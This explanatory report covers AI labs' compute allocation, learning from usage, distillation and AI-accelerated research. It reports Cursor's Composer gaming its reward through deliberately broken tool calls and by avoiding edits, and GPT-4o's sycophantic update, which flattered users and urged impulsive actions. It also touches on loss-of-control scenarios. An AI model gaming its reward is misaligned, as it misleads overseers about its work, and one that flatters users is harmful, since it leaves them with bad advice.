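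Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, reached the same conclusion in remarks covered by IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. He said that outsiders generally overestimate what it takes to train Claude and that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms, though compute remains essential to research. *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that better methods account for perhaps 60 to 80 percent of overall progress.

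A lab that postpones a large training run therefore does not free most of its research compute. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying the pretraining of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve its safeguards. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research is continuing, which Amodei expects to make up for some, but by no means all, of the delay. Anthropic has also moved dozens of engineers from capability work to safety and security, and plans to move more than 100 others.

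### The closure of Sora

A developer short of chips can also move them from one product to another, as OpenAI did with its video generator, Sora. OpenAI introduced Sora in 2024 and released a better model, Sora 2, in September 2025, together with an app for making short videos and sharing them in a feed. Altman compared the launch to a "'ChatGPT for creativity' moment", and the app went to the top of Apple's download chart. People soon filled it with fake videos of Altman, which he encouraged, and film studios worried about their copyrights. OpenAI responded with controls that let rights holders block the use of their characters. Disney then agreed to license more than 200 of its characters for three years and planned to invest $1 billion in OpenAI.

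Downloads of the Sora app fell from 3.3 million in November to 1.1 million in February, according to data from the analytics firm Appfigures cited in The Indian Express' *Why OpenAI is shutting down its viral AI video app Sora*. On 24 March 2026 OpenAI announced that it was closing the app and ending developers' API access to Sora. It also dropped a plan to build video generation into ChatGPT. The Disney deal collapsed, and the Sora team moved to research on robotics and on simulating the physical world.

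The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI closed Sora to free chips for coding and business products based on its next model, code-named Spud. Futurism's summary of the report adds that neither Sora's bills nor its copyright problems were the motive. OpenAI's finance chief, Friar, spoke of "hard choices" about where to use its capacity, according to City AM's *OpenAI sharpens its focus as Sora falls and funding web tightens*. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications, had told staff the week before to concentrate on business customers and cut down on "side quests". At the time, Anthropic led in selling coding agents to businesses, while consumers supplied about 60 percent of OpenAI's revenue.

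A shortage of chips can make it sensible to close a profitable product. Suppose a video costs $1 to generate and brings in $1.30. If a coding agent could bring in $5 on the same chips, the company gives up $3.70 in sales by making the video. OpenAI has not published figures showing whether Sora was even this profitable, and falling downloads meant the company had less to lose by closing it.

Not all of OpenAI's cuts were about compute. On the day it announced Sora's closure, it confirmed that it was moving away from Instant Checkout, which let people buy goods inside ChatGPT, saying the first version had been too inflexible. A checkout page needs little computing, so that cut probably saved staff time more than chips. OpenAI also planned to combine ChatGPT, its Atlas web browser and its Codex coding agent in one desktop program.

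In October, The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* reported that OpenAI intended to bring the video model back. Google and Elon Musk's xAI had kept developing their own video models. OpenAI has not explained the change, but if it closed Sora for lack of chips, having more of them would be a good reason to reopen it.

### Gan's model of the three shares

The economist Li Gan has worked out what happens when a lab changes the balance. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, imagines one lab and a regulator who can set its shares. Capability research gets a share x of the compute, safety research gets s, and customers get i (for inference), so that

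x + s + i = 1

and a percentage point given to one use has to come from another. Gan starts with 50 percent for capability research, 5 percent for safety and 45 percent for customers. These are assumptions, and they give customers a good deal more than Anthropic's accounts do.

Capability research advances at the speed

speed = φ · √(xK)

where K is the lab's total compute, which doubles every six months, and φ is how productive research is with the lab's current best model. The square root means that halving research's share cuts its speed to 71 percent, since the lab drops its least useful experiments first. In Gan's scenario, a lab at full speed takes 18 months to get from AI that can automate coding to AI that clearly outperforms the best human experts. With half the research share it takes 22.1 months. If total compute were not growing, the delay would be 7.5 months instead of 4.1. Growth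 shortens it because the slower lab reaches the later stages with more chips.

Slowing down gives a lab longer to learn about safety before each stronger model arrives, but it also exposes the lab for longer to the dangers of the models it already has. Gan assumes that half of what a lab learns about safety needs no dedicated compute and that compute for the other half brings diminishing returns, so doubling the safety share of compute from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by only about a fifth. In the scenario, there is a 75 percent chance that people permanently lose control of AI if development continues at full speed. Gan takes this figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and does not present it as an estimate.

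The regulator then has to decide whether extra safety compute should come from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers reduces their service immediately. If it comes from research, every better model arrives later, and so does the day when the lab finishes its capability research and can give those chips to customers. How much this later handover matters depends on whether customers can use the chips.

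| Stage | Capability research | Safety research | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 50% | 5% | 45% |
| Extra safety compute taken from customers | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% |
| After completion, if customers can use all the freed chips | none needed | 5% | 95% |
| After completion, if they can use none of them | none needed | 5% | 45% |

Gan's main case assumes that customers can immediately use all the compute freed at completion. Finishing is then so valuable to them that taking the safety compute from their current share loses less value than taking it from capability research, which would delay completion. If customers can use none of the freed compute, they lose much less from a delay, and taking the safety compute from capability research loses less value. The two options lose equal value when customers can use 63.5 percent of the lab's compute after completion.

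Anthropic's unmet demand partly supports the assumption. But customers would have to find a use for more than twice as much compute at once, and organisations have been slow to reorganise their work around AI. Gan also cites a warning in Anthropic's prospectus that the company could be left with leased infrastructure poorly suited to its needs, which might happen with chips installed for training. If the compute reaches customers gradually, earlier completion is worth even more in Gan's main calculation, because it brings the whole expansion forward. A limit on how much customers can ever use would make earlier completion worth less.

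The answer also changes if capability research starts with more than about 64 percent of the compute. A lab that devotes more of its compute to research loses less time from the same cut. Cutting a 70 percent share by five points slows research by 3.6 percent, while cutting a 50 percent share by five points slows it by 5.1 percent. Gan argues that Anthropic is already past the 64 percent level, because its accounts put at least 73 percent of compute spending outside paying customers. However, that figure includes free users. Taking the 66 percent for training, research and internal use and subtracting 6 percent of that for safety leaves about 62 percent. This is too close to the threshold to settle the question, particularly because some of the internal use is not research.

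A lab could also slow its research by moving compute from research to customers. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies publish audited figures for how they use their compute and then move much of it away from capability research. In their illustration, capability research falls from 64 percent of compute to 19 percent, and customers' share rises from 19 percent to 51 percent. Under Gan's square-root rule, research would run at about 54 percent of its earlier speed, while customers would have 2.7 times as much compute. Even if the lab had to halve its prices to sell all of it, revenue would rise by about a third. Világgazdaság similarly suggests that Anthropic's delay could improve profits by shifting attention to the models the company already sells. The gain might not last, since customers would have less reason to pay a premium once rivals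 had caught up.

Such a rule must separate capability research from other work, but much of the work serves several purposes. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, note that the simplest definition would count everything an AI company does. They propose a narrower one that excludes some safety and product work, but would rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up capability research.

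Gan's model omits the reinvestment loop, so customers' payments do not buy chips and total compute grows at the same rate whatever the lab sells. Gan argues that labs order most of their compute years ahead, which is a reasonable defence over 18 months. But some compute follows sales more quickly, as Anthropic's $5 billion of short-term capacity in the third quarter shows. If the model included customers' payments, taking chips from customers would also reduce the lab's future compute, and the case for taking them from capability research instead would be stronger.

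## What developers and their rivals learn from a product in use

Running a model for customers also produces records of what they asked for and how well the model did. If a developer is allowed to use those records, some of the computing power it uses to serve customers produces data for research.

The simplest records are ratings. ChatGPT users can mark an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or say which of two answers they prefer. OpenAI can use these judgements as a reward in post-training, or to choose between two versions of a model. A programmer who deletes a suggested line gives a similar judgement without being asked. Developers can use records of whole tasks to decide what to put into practice exercises and tests, and failures show them which tests they lacked. Attempted misuse mostly helps them improve safeguards. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers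 operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including fraud, surveillance and cyberattacks. Anthropic used what it learned from them to strengthen its defences.

### Training on accepted and rejected code

Cursor is a code editor whose Tab feature predicts the programmer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion. The programmer accepts it by pressing the Tab key. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jain and two colleagues (2025) explain how Cursor trains the model behind this feature on its users' choices.

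The model runs whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, more than 400 million times a day. Each time it either shows a suggestion or shows nothing, and Cursor records what the programmer did next. It then converts the record into a reward. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

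0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25 percent, so a model that maximises its reward shows no suggestion when p is lower. Cursor's real formula also accounts for the length of the suggestion and for further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

Next, Cursor adjusts the model's parameters in the direction

average of R · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here s is the state of the programmer's code, a is the action the model took, π(a | s) is the probability the model gave that action, and R is the reward. ∇ log π is the change in parameters that would make the action more likely. A positive reward therefore makes the action more likely and a negative one makes it less likely, in proportion to the size of the reward.

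The formula is valid only for actions that the current model produced. After an update, the old records come from a slightly different model, so Cursor has to release the new version to users and collect new records. Each cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours, during which roughly 25 to 33 million requests arrive.

The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, they accepted almost exactly as many suggestions as before but rejected fewer. If they had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions from the old model, they would have rejected 70, and the new model would have cut that to about 49. The model had become better at judging when not to make a suggestion, which is valuable in an editor but is little evidence that it could write better code.

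Cursor later used the same method on Composer, its coding agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours in which Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the model, tests it for new faults and releases it. In a live comparison with the previous version, the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28 percent more often, and users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

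Composer also learned to exploit the scoring. Cursor had been discarding records in which the agent called a tool incorrectly, so the agent learned to avoid the penalty by making broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. The engineers started counting broken calls as failures and changed the reward formula when they noticed that the agent was editing less and less.

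Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to cheat than a simulated test, since people who need working code will complain when they don't get it. The argument is a good one when applied to programming, where users soon find out whether the code runs, but someone who asks a chatbot for marriage advice may never find out whether it was good.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

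OpenAI had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in separate tests, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. The ratings probably made the flattery worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. In some cases, memory also made it worse.

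Testing each change separately could miss this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary signal scores a frank answer 2 points above a flattering one, and that two training changes each raise the flattering answer's score by 1.2 points. Either change alone leaves the frank answer 0.8 points ahead, but both together put the flattering answer 0.4 points ahead.

The combined model then went through OpenAI's usual checks. It generally did well on automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Staff had discussed the risk of flattery, and OpenAI was researching emotional reliance, but none of the automated tests that counted towards the launch decision measured flattery. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users. A small group of real users tried the model and seemed to like it. That trial relied on ratings, side-by-side preferences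 and usage, so it was a weak check on a model whose training had just given more weight to users' approval.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and had not identified flattery as the problem. OpenAI went with the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions, and later called this "the wrong call".

By Sunday the problem was clear. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It acknowledged in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Users can give a thumbs-up within seconds, but the effects of bad advice may take months to appear, too late for anyone to connect them with a particular answer.

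OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy and promised to block launches over problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, even when user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testers' judgments, let volunteers try some models earlier, and announce small updates along with their known limitations. OpenAI also learned that many customers had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been less common a year before and had not been a main focus of its safety work.

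### Records that developers may not use

Developers may also need users' permission to train on their conversations. Until 2025 Anthropic trained on consumers' conversations only if they had switched the setting on. In August of that year it announced that it would ask all users of its Free, Pro and Max plans to choose, and existing users had to decide by 8 October to keep using Claude. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) presents this as giving users control. Wheeler's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (2025) describes it as a move from opt-in to opt-out, since Anthropic may use the data unless the user disables the setting. Both descriptions fit, but the switch to opt-out probably brought in more data because many people leave settings unchanged.

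If a user lets Anthropic train on their conversations, the company keeps their data for five years. Otherwise it keeps the data for 30 days. The new terms apply only to new or resumed conversations, and Anthropic does not train on conversations that the user deletes.

The change did not cover business, government or education customers, or anyone who uses Claude through the API, including through Amazon's and Google's clouds. These customers make up a large part of Anthropic's business. Companies have good reason to insist on the exclusion, because their conversations contain trade secrets and their competitors may use the same model. Conversations inside banks and hospitals could teach a model a great deal about the work that developers hope to automate, but they are the hardest to obtain. Programming is a partial exception, since the consumer terms cover Claude Code when people use it on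 a personal plan.

### What competitors learn

Competitors can also learn from a model on sale by distilling it. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, but in February 2026 it accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the accusation.

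DeepSeek had Claude write out the reasoning behind answers Claude had already given, which produced examples of step-by-step thinking to train on. It also used Claude as the reward model for its own training by having it grade answers against a marking guide. When Anthropic released a new model in the middle of MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A developer's lead over a competitor that trains on its models' outputs can therefore start to shrink within a day of a release.

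By September, Anthropic had counted more than 180 million messages that five Chinese firms had collected in five months, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. Better detection may explain some of the increase.

Anthropic attributes 5 to 7 percent of its revenue to rule-breaking customers, but its prospectus does not identify them, so it is unclear how much of that revenue came from copying. Sostav's *Anthropic могла заработать до $2,3 млрд на нарушителях правил доступа к Claude* puts the sum at $1.66 billion to $2.33 billion and notes that the violations include reselling access without permission and using Claude in countries where Anthropic does not offer it, such as Russia. If the 180 million messages accounted for even the lower sum, each would have cost more than $9, which at the price of Opus 5.5 buys about 460,000 tokens of output, as much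 text as several novels. The copying that Anthropic has counted therefore probably accounted for a small part of this revenue, although Anthropic may have missed a good deal more copying.

Anthropic expects the share of revenue from rule-breakers to fall because it expanded its enforcement in August and September. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) adds that some customers may return under new accounts, and that the estimate could change as Anthropic finds violations it had missed. Anthropic now also charges for some requests that Claude refuses because they look like copying. It reports that its measures have cut the data collected by customers who make such requests by 90 to 99 percent, but does not promise that the reduction will last.

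Distillation clearly works. Hindustan Times describes a small DeepSeek model whose score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent after DeepSeek trained it on 800,000 examples from its strongest model. A model close to the frontier would gain less than this weak one did, because its teacher would be only slightly better. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* in The Straits Times and found that distillation had spread from research into ordinary industrial use.

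The best available figure for distillation's effect on the race is an estimate by Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington. He thinks that China's lag behind the best American models, which researchers put at three to six months, could almost double without distillation. Anthropic claims that the Chinese developers' advances "depend in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, since it supports the export controls on chips that rapid Chinese progress seems to discredit. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, also consider distillation's influence plausibly significant, but they list it alongside smuggled chips, espionage and China's own talent, computing power and data.

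Some Chinese developers doubt that copying can put them in the lead. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, told his staff in July that the company would not use distillation to improve its models, because it could close the gap with rivals but would hardly let ByteDance overtake them. He accepted that ByteDance was falling behind as a result.

Anthropic's restrictions may not provide a clear test of Khan's estimate, because the United States also tightened its chip controls in November. If the data harvest really has fallen by 90 percent or more, Chinese models should start to lag further behind, but it will be difficult to tell which measure is responsible.

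### How much progress comes from usage data

The published evidence suggests that users' data have directly contributed little to recent gains in general capability, and more to making products pleasant and convenient. Cursor is probably among the companies best placed to learn from use, since it gets a huge number of requests from users who can judge the results, yet its measured gains for Composer were 2 to 3 percent. Jackson and colleagues say that simulated coding environments are still the main way to train such models. Live data help most with learning about the person giving the instructions, who is the hardest part to simulate.

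Developers have put much more computing power into training that does not depend on customers. Hindustan Times reports that American firms now spend more than half of their computing resources on reinforcement learning and related methods, up from a twentieth in early 2024. Much of this training uses problems whose answers can be checked. Jain and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that most other developers trained on fixed datasets or paid people to judge answers, and released a new model only every few months. Some may have changed their practices since then.

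Usage could matter more indirectly, by showing a developer what to train for. If thousands of customers ask an agent to move old databases to new systems and it keeps failing at the same step, the developer knows which training exercise to build next, and can build it without training on customers' conversations. The gains would look like the result of better simulated training, so nobody outside the company could trace them to the customers.

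Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published the share of its training data that comes from users, or a comparison of the same frontier model trained with and without that data. Anthropic has not disclosed how many consumers let it use their conversations. Kaplan's figures, which trace Claude Sonnet's gains to training after pretraining, do not separate users' data from simulated tasks or judgements from paid raters.

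Longer tasks will change what developers can learn. Users already interrupt Claude Code less often, which is convenient for them but gives Anthropic fewer corrections to learn from. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback on long tasks to become rarer but clearer, because users will judge a finished result. But a single judgment of a task with several hundred steps does little to show which step went wrong.

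## How commercial coding tools speed up AI research

AI developers can also benefit from using their own products. Claude Code and Codex now do much of the engineering behind Anthropic's and OpenAI's next models, so improving these tools speeds up the development of those models. Google's AlphaEvolve also speeds up AI development, but only on problems whose solutions can be scored automatically, while a coding agent can help with almost any job that involves software.

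Most jobs in AI research involve coding. Staff write programs to prepare data, train models and test them, and spend a lot of time finding out why a run has failed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text and access to the computers, and Claude tried one setting at a time until it found the cause, which took about two hours. Anthropic estimates that this work would normally take two to three days.

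Before Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, Claude wrote a few percent of the code the company added to its codebase. By May 2026 it wrote more than 80 percent. Mint reports from the prospectus that Claude wrote 90 percent of contributions that September, and that in the third quarter the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day as in 2024.

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day the research staff worked. The median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at the prices customers pay, or about $150,000 over 250 working days.

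### What 45 times as much code means

Judging by Anthropic's figures, the amount of code is a poor measure of progress. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024. If the third-quarter figure of 45 measures the same thing, output per engineer rose more than fivefold in three months, and it is hard to believe that research sped up nearly that much. Anthropic may have changed how it measures output, or a few people running hundreds of agents may have pulled up the average.

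The 90 percent figure is also odd. If Claude wrote 90 percent of 45 times the 2024 amount, the other 10 percent would be 4.5 times everything Anthropic's engineers contributed in 2024, and they were surely not typing more than before. The remainder is probably so large partly because the code Anthropic does not credit to Claude includes code that other programs generated.

People also ask for more code when getting it takes almost no effort. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years. The fixes made Anthropic's service more reliable but didn't save four years of research time, because the company would never have assigned anyone to the job. For a similar reason, a writer at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that even if AI wrote 90 percent of the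 code, engineers would probably be less than twice as productive.

Staff estimates are a slightly more relevant measure. In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with having no AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though Anthropic believes the true figure was somewhat lower. In May METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff for its small sample, its framing and its lack of detail.

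### The bottleneck formula

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, of which 40 go on writing code and 60 on everything else, such as deciding what to try, waiting for experiments and interpreting the results. If an agent makes the coding ten times faster, it takes 4 hours instead of 40. The project now takes 64 hours, so it goes 100/64, or 1.56, times as fast. In general, if a share f of the work becomes k times faster,

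speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Increasing k soon stops helping, while increasing f helps a great deal:

| Share of the work that gets faster | 10 times faster | 45 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.56 | 1.64 | 1.67 |
| 60% | 2.17 | 2.42 | 2.50 |
| 80% | 3.57 | 4.59 | 5.00 |

If engineers spend 60 percent of their time on work other than coding, writing code 45 times faster lets them finish little more work than writing it ten times faster. To produce the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, agents would have to speed up roughly 80 percent of the job.

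Anthropic met this problem when its engineers began producing far more code and human review became the bottleneck. The company now has Claude read every proposed change first. In a test on old code, the automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website. Automating part of the review raises f, and so does each further kind of work that agents learn to do. At OpenAI, researchers used agents more for every type of research work between January and August, with notable growth in technical help and in monitoring runs. High-level planning remained a tiny fraction of their requests. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed someone to step in at least once.

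The formula assumes that people do the same work as before, only faster. But they may switch to work that agents are good at, such as running ten quick experiments instead of thinking hard about one. The real gain can then be larger than the formula gives.

### What trials with programmers found

Programmers are poor judges of how much AI helps them. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), METR recruited 16 experienced programmers, who listed 246 tasks they wanted to do on mature software projects. They had worked on those projects for an average of five years. METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. When the programmers could use AI, they mostly chose the editor Cursor with Claude models.

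Tasks took programmers 19 percent longer with AI, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent longer. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20 percent. They knew their code very well and used tools from early 2025, so the result is weak evidence about newcomers or current agents. But the gap between their estimates and the measured times shows why a survey in which staff report a fourfold gain needs checking.

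METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten programmers from the first trial and 47 new ones, and collected data on more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning programmers took 18 percent less time (confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more), and the new ones took 4 percent less (from 15 percent less to 9 percent more) (METR, 2026). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference for either group.

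By then many programmers didn't want to work without AI, which made the comparison unreliable. Some declined to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it, which would have shown the largest gains. Others ran several agents at once and couldn't say how long any one task had taken. METR thinks its estimates are probably too low and calls the data very weak evidence for the size of the gain.

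METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* is more relevant to AI research. METR carried out the assessment inside Anthropic from August to October 2026 and, according to a summary by Globaia, drew on internal data, scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed around 80 percent of the speed-up to AI and ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause.

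| Measure | Gain |
|---|---|
| Code per Anthropic engineer per day, third quarter of 2026 against 2024 | 45 times |
| Output of Anthropic's research staff, by their own estimate, March 2026 | 4 times |
| Pace of improvement in Anthropic's models, METR's estimate, October 2026 | 2 times |
| Speed of returning programmers on their own projects, METR's second trial | 1.2 times |

These figures measure different things at different times, but they shrink as the measure gets closer to finished work. If AI accounts for 80 percent of the doubling, it alone has made research about 1.8 times as fast. The bottleneck formula gives the same speedup when half the work becomes ten times faster.

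The 80 percent is METR's guess, and it is uncertain because other things changed too. METR thinks that causes other than AI assistance played a large role in late 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models.

### Choosing the experiments

If agents take over the coding, deciding which experiments to run becomes a larger part of the remaining work. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested whether models can make these decisions too. They gave each model a research problem and had it plan experiments but write no code. A separate agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, coded each experiment, ran it on a single H100 chip and reported the results, and the model then planned the next one. Each attempt ended after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours in total.

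The eight tasks are secret so that no model can train on them, but Jaffe and Sherburn published a similar one. In it, the researcher has about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages and must choose 500 million to train a small model on. A lower average loss across the nine languages gives a better score. Some of the languages are rare in the raw text, so the researcher must decide how often to repeat them and how much low-quality text to throw away.

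Twenty-four human experts attempted the tasks under the same limits and with the same coding agent, and the best attempt on each task became the standard. Jaffe and Sherburn divided the chip time the expert needed by the chip time the model needed to reach the same score. This ratio averaged 2.3 for Claude Opus 5.5, with an interval from 1.15 to 4.37, so the model needed roughly 17 hours where the expert needed 40. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, against $9,123 for an expert, including salary.

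This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. The quality of the final results has doubled about every 14.6 months throughout. Both trends can hold because experiments bring ever smaller gains as a project goes on, so a model that does only slightly better in the end may have passed the expert's final score many hours earlier. Which trend matters more depends on whether a lab wants the same discoveries sooner or discoveries that its people would not have made.

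None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component that was new to the literature. The experts' submissions didn't either, so this may reflect how little anyone can invent in 40 hours of chip time. The experts were better at judging whether a result was real. The best of them measured how much scores varied by chance and ignored any improvement smaller than that, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

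The tasks also come with a quick, reliable score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to be sure how large the drop is, but one would expect a drop.

TasteVal also leaves out the choice of problem, where models look weaker. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two AI safety research proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and about 77 percent for people. Anthropic found a similar limit in its researchers' sessions with Claude. At 129 points where a researcher had gone down a wrong path, Mythos Preview suggested a better next step 64 percent of the time, up from 51 percent for the best model five months earlier. At 127 points where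 the researcher had chosen well, it improved on the researcher's choice only about 20 percent of the time.

### When progress speeds itself up

If better models make research faster, and faster research produces better models, progress could in principle keep accelerating without any more people or chips. Economists describe the conditions with a growth equation:

dA/dt = A^(1−b) · R^c

A is the efficiency of the methods, so doubling A halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability. R is research effort, which includes people's work, AI's work and experiments. The exponent c measures how much extra effort helps, and b measures how quickly new improvements get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

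growth rate of A = R^c / A^b

If R stays the same, the growth rate falls as A rises, because the easy improvements have already been made. Now suppose that AI does the research and R rises in proportion to A. The growth rate becomes A^(c−b), so progress speeds up if c is larger than b and slows down if c is smaller. With c = 1 and b = 0.5, the growth rate doubles every time A quadruples. With c = 0.5 and b = 1, it halves every time A quadruples, even though AI does all the research.

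Nobody can observe c and b directly, but their ratio shows up in past growth. If A has been growing at a steady rate, R^c and A^b must have been growing equally fast, which means that

c/b = ln(yearly growth factor of A) / ln(yearly growth factor of R)

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, take both factors to be about three, which gives a ratio of 1, on the boundary. The ratio changes a lot with other estimates of A's growth. A factor of 2.5, one estimate for frontier pretraining, gives 0.8. A factor of 3.5, an estimate that covers every stage of training, gives 1.1, and a tenfold estimate gives 2.1. Research effort may also have grown faster than threefold lately, which would lower all of these ratios.

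The other condition is that R keeps up with A, and so far it hasn't. Cunningham and colleagues measure ability on Epoch AI's capability index, where multiplying A by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points. Research effort therefore keeps pace only if it grows about 15 percent with each point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than the model that Anthropic released alongside Claude Code in early 2025. Even if the staff's estimate of a fourfold gain were right, R would have grown only about 9 percent per point, or about 0.56 times as fast as A. A twofold gain would mean about 4 percent per point.

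At 0.56, c would have to be at least 1.8 times b for progress to sustain its own acceleration. Only the tenfold estimate of A's growth would meet that condition. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is probably not strong enough yet but is getting stronger, since recent models have helped researchers far more than early ones did.

A loop can make a large difference even if it cannot sustain itself. If labs keep adding people and chips at a steady rate, c equals b, and R rises 0.56 percent for every 1 percent rise in A, then the growth rate of A eventually settles at about 2.3 times what it would be without AI's help (1/(1 − 0.56)), though getting there would take a while.

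### Chips for experiments

The main reason to expect the feedback loop between coding tools and AI research to stay weak is that the research depends on experiments, which need chips. An agent can write the code for a training run in minutes, but writing the code faster doesn't shorten the run.

How much this matters depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. Suppose research effort is half thinking and half experiments, and AI multiplies the thinking by ten. If neither can replace the other, the bottleneck formula applies. Research then goes 1.8 times as fast, and no amount of extra thinking can make it more than twice as fast. If researchers can partly make up for fewer experiments with more thinking, so that R = √(thinking × experiments), research goes √10, or 3.2, times as fast, and more thinking can keep speeding it up without limit. Cunningham and colleagues report that an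 attempt to measure which case is closer to the truth was inconclusive.

An episode at OpenAI suggests that its researchers are short of chips. On 7 August 2026, the company restricted work on its Astra model to more secure systems. In the following week, chip use for training experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent, but researchers used more chips for other models, which made up about 85 percent of the drop. They evidently had other experiments waiting. OpenAI expects compute to become a more important limit as other limits disappear.

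Better judgement could let labs do more research with the chips they have, because they don't need to run an experiment if a model can predict its result. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. The best models had closed about half the gap between the accuracy of repeating the previous score and the best accuracy that random variation allows. If the trend continued, models would close 90 percent of the gap by October 2030.

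On TasteVal, each 4.6-point gain on the capability index doubled what a model could get out of its chip time, so each point is equivalent to about 15 percent more experimental compute. Jaffe and Sherburn added this to the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues. If AI ran all the research, the loop would sustain itself over most of the range of plausible assumptions. If a third of research spending still went to people, the loop would sustain itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all if experiments took more than about 30 percent of spending. Experiments probably already take more than that at the leading labs.

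Jaffe and Sherburn also put their estimate into a forecasting model by the AI Futures Project. The estimate brought the model's median date for superintelligence forward from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that the three-month doubling continues and that tests on one chip represent research on many thousands.

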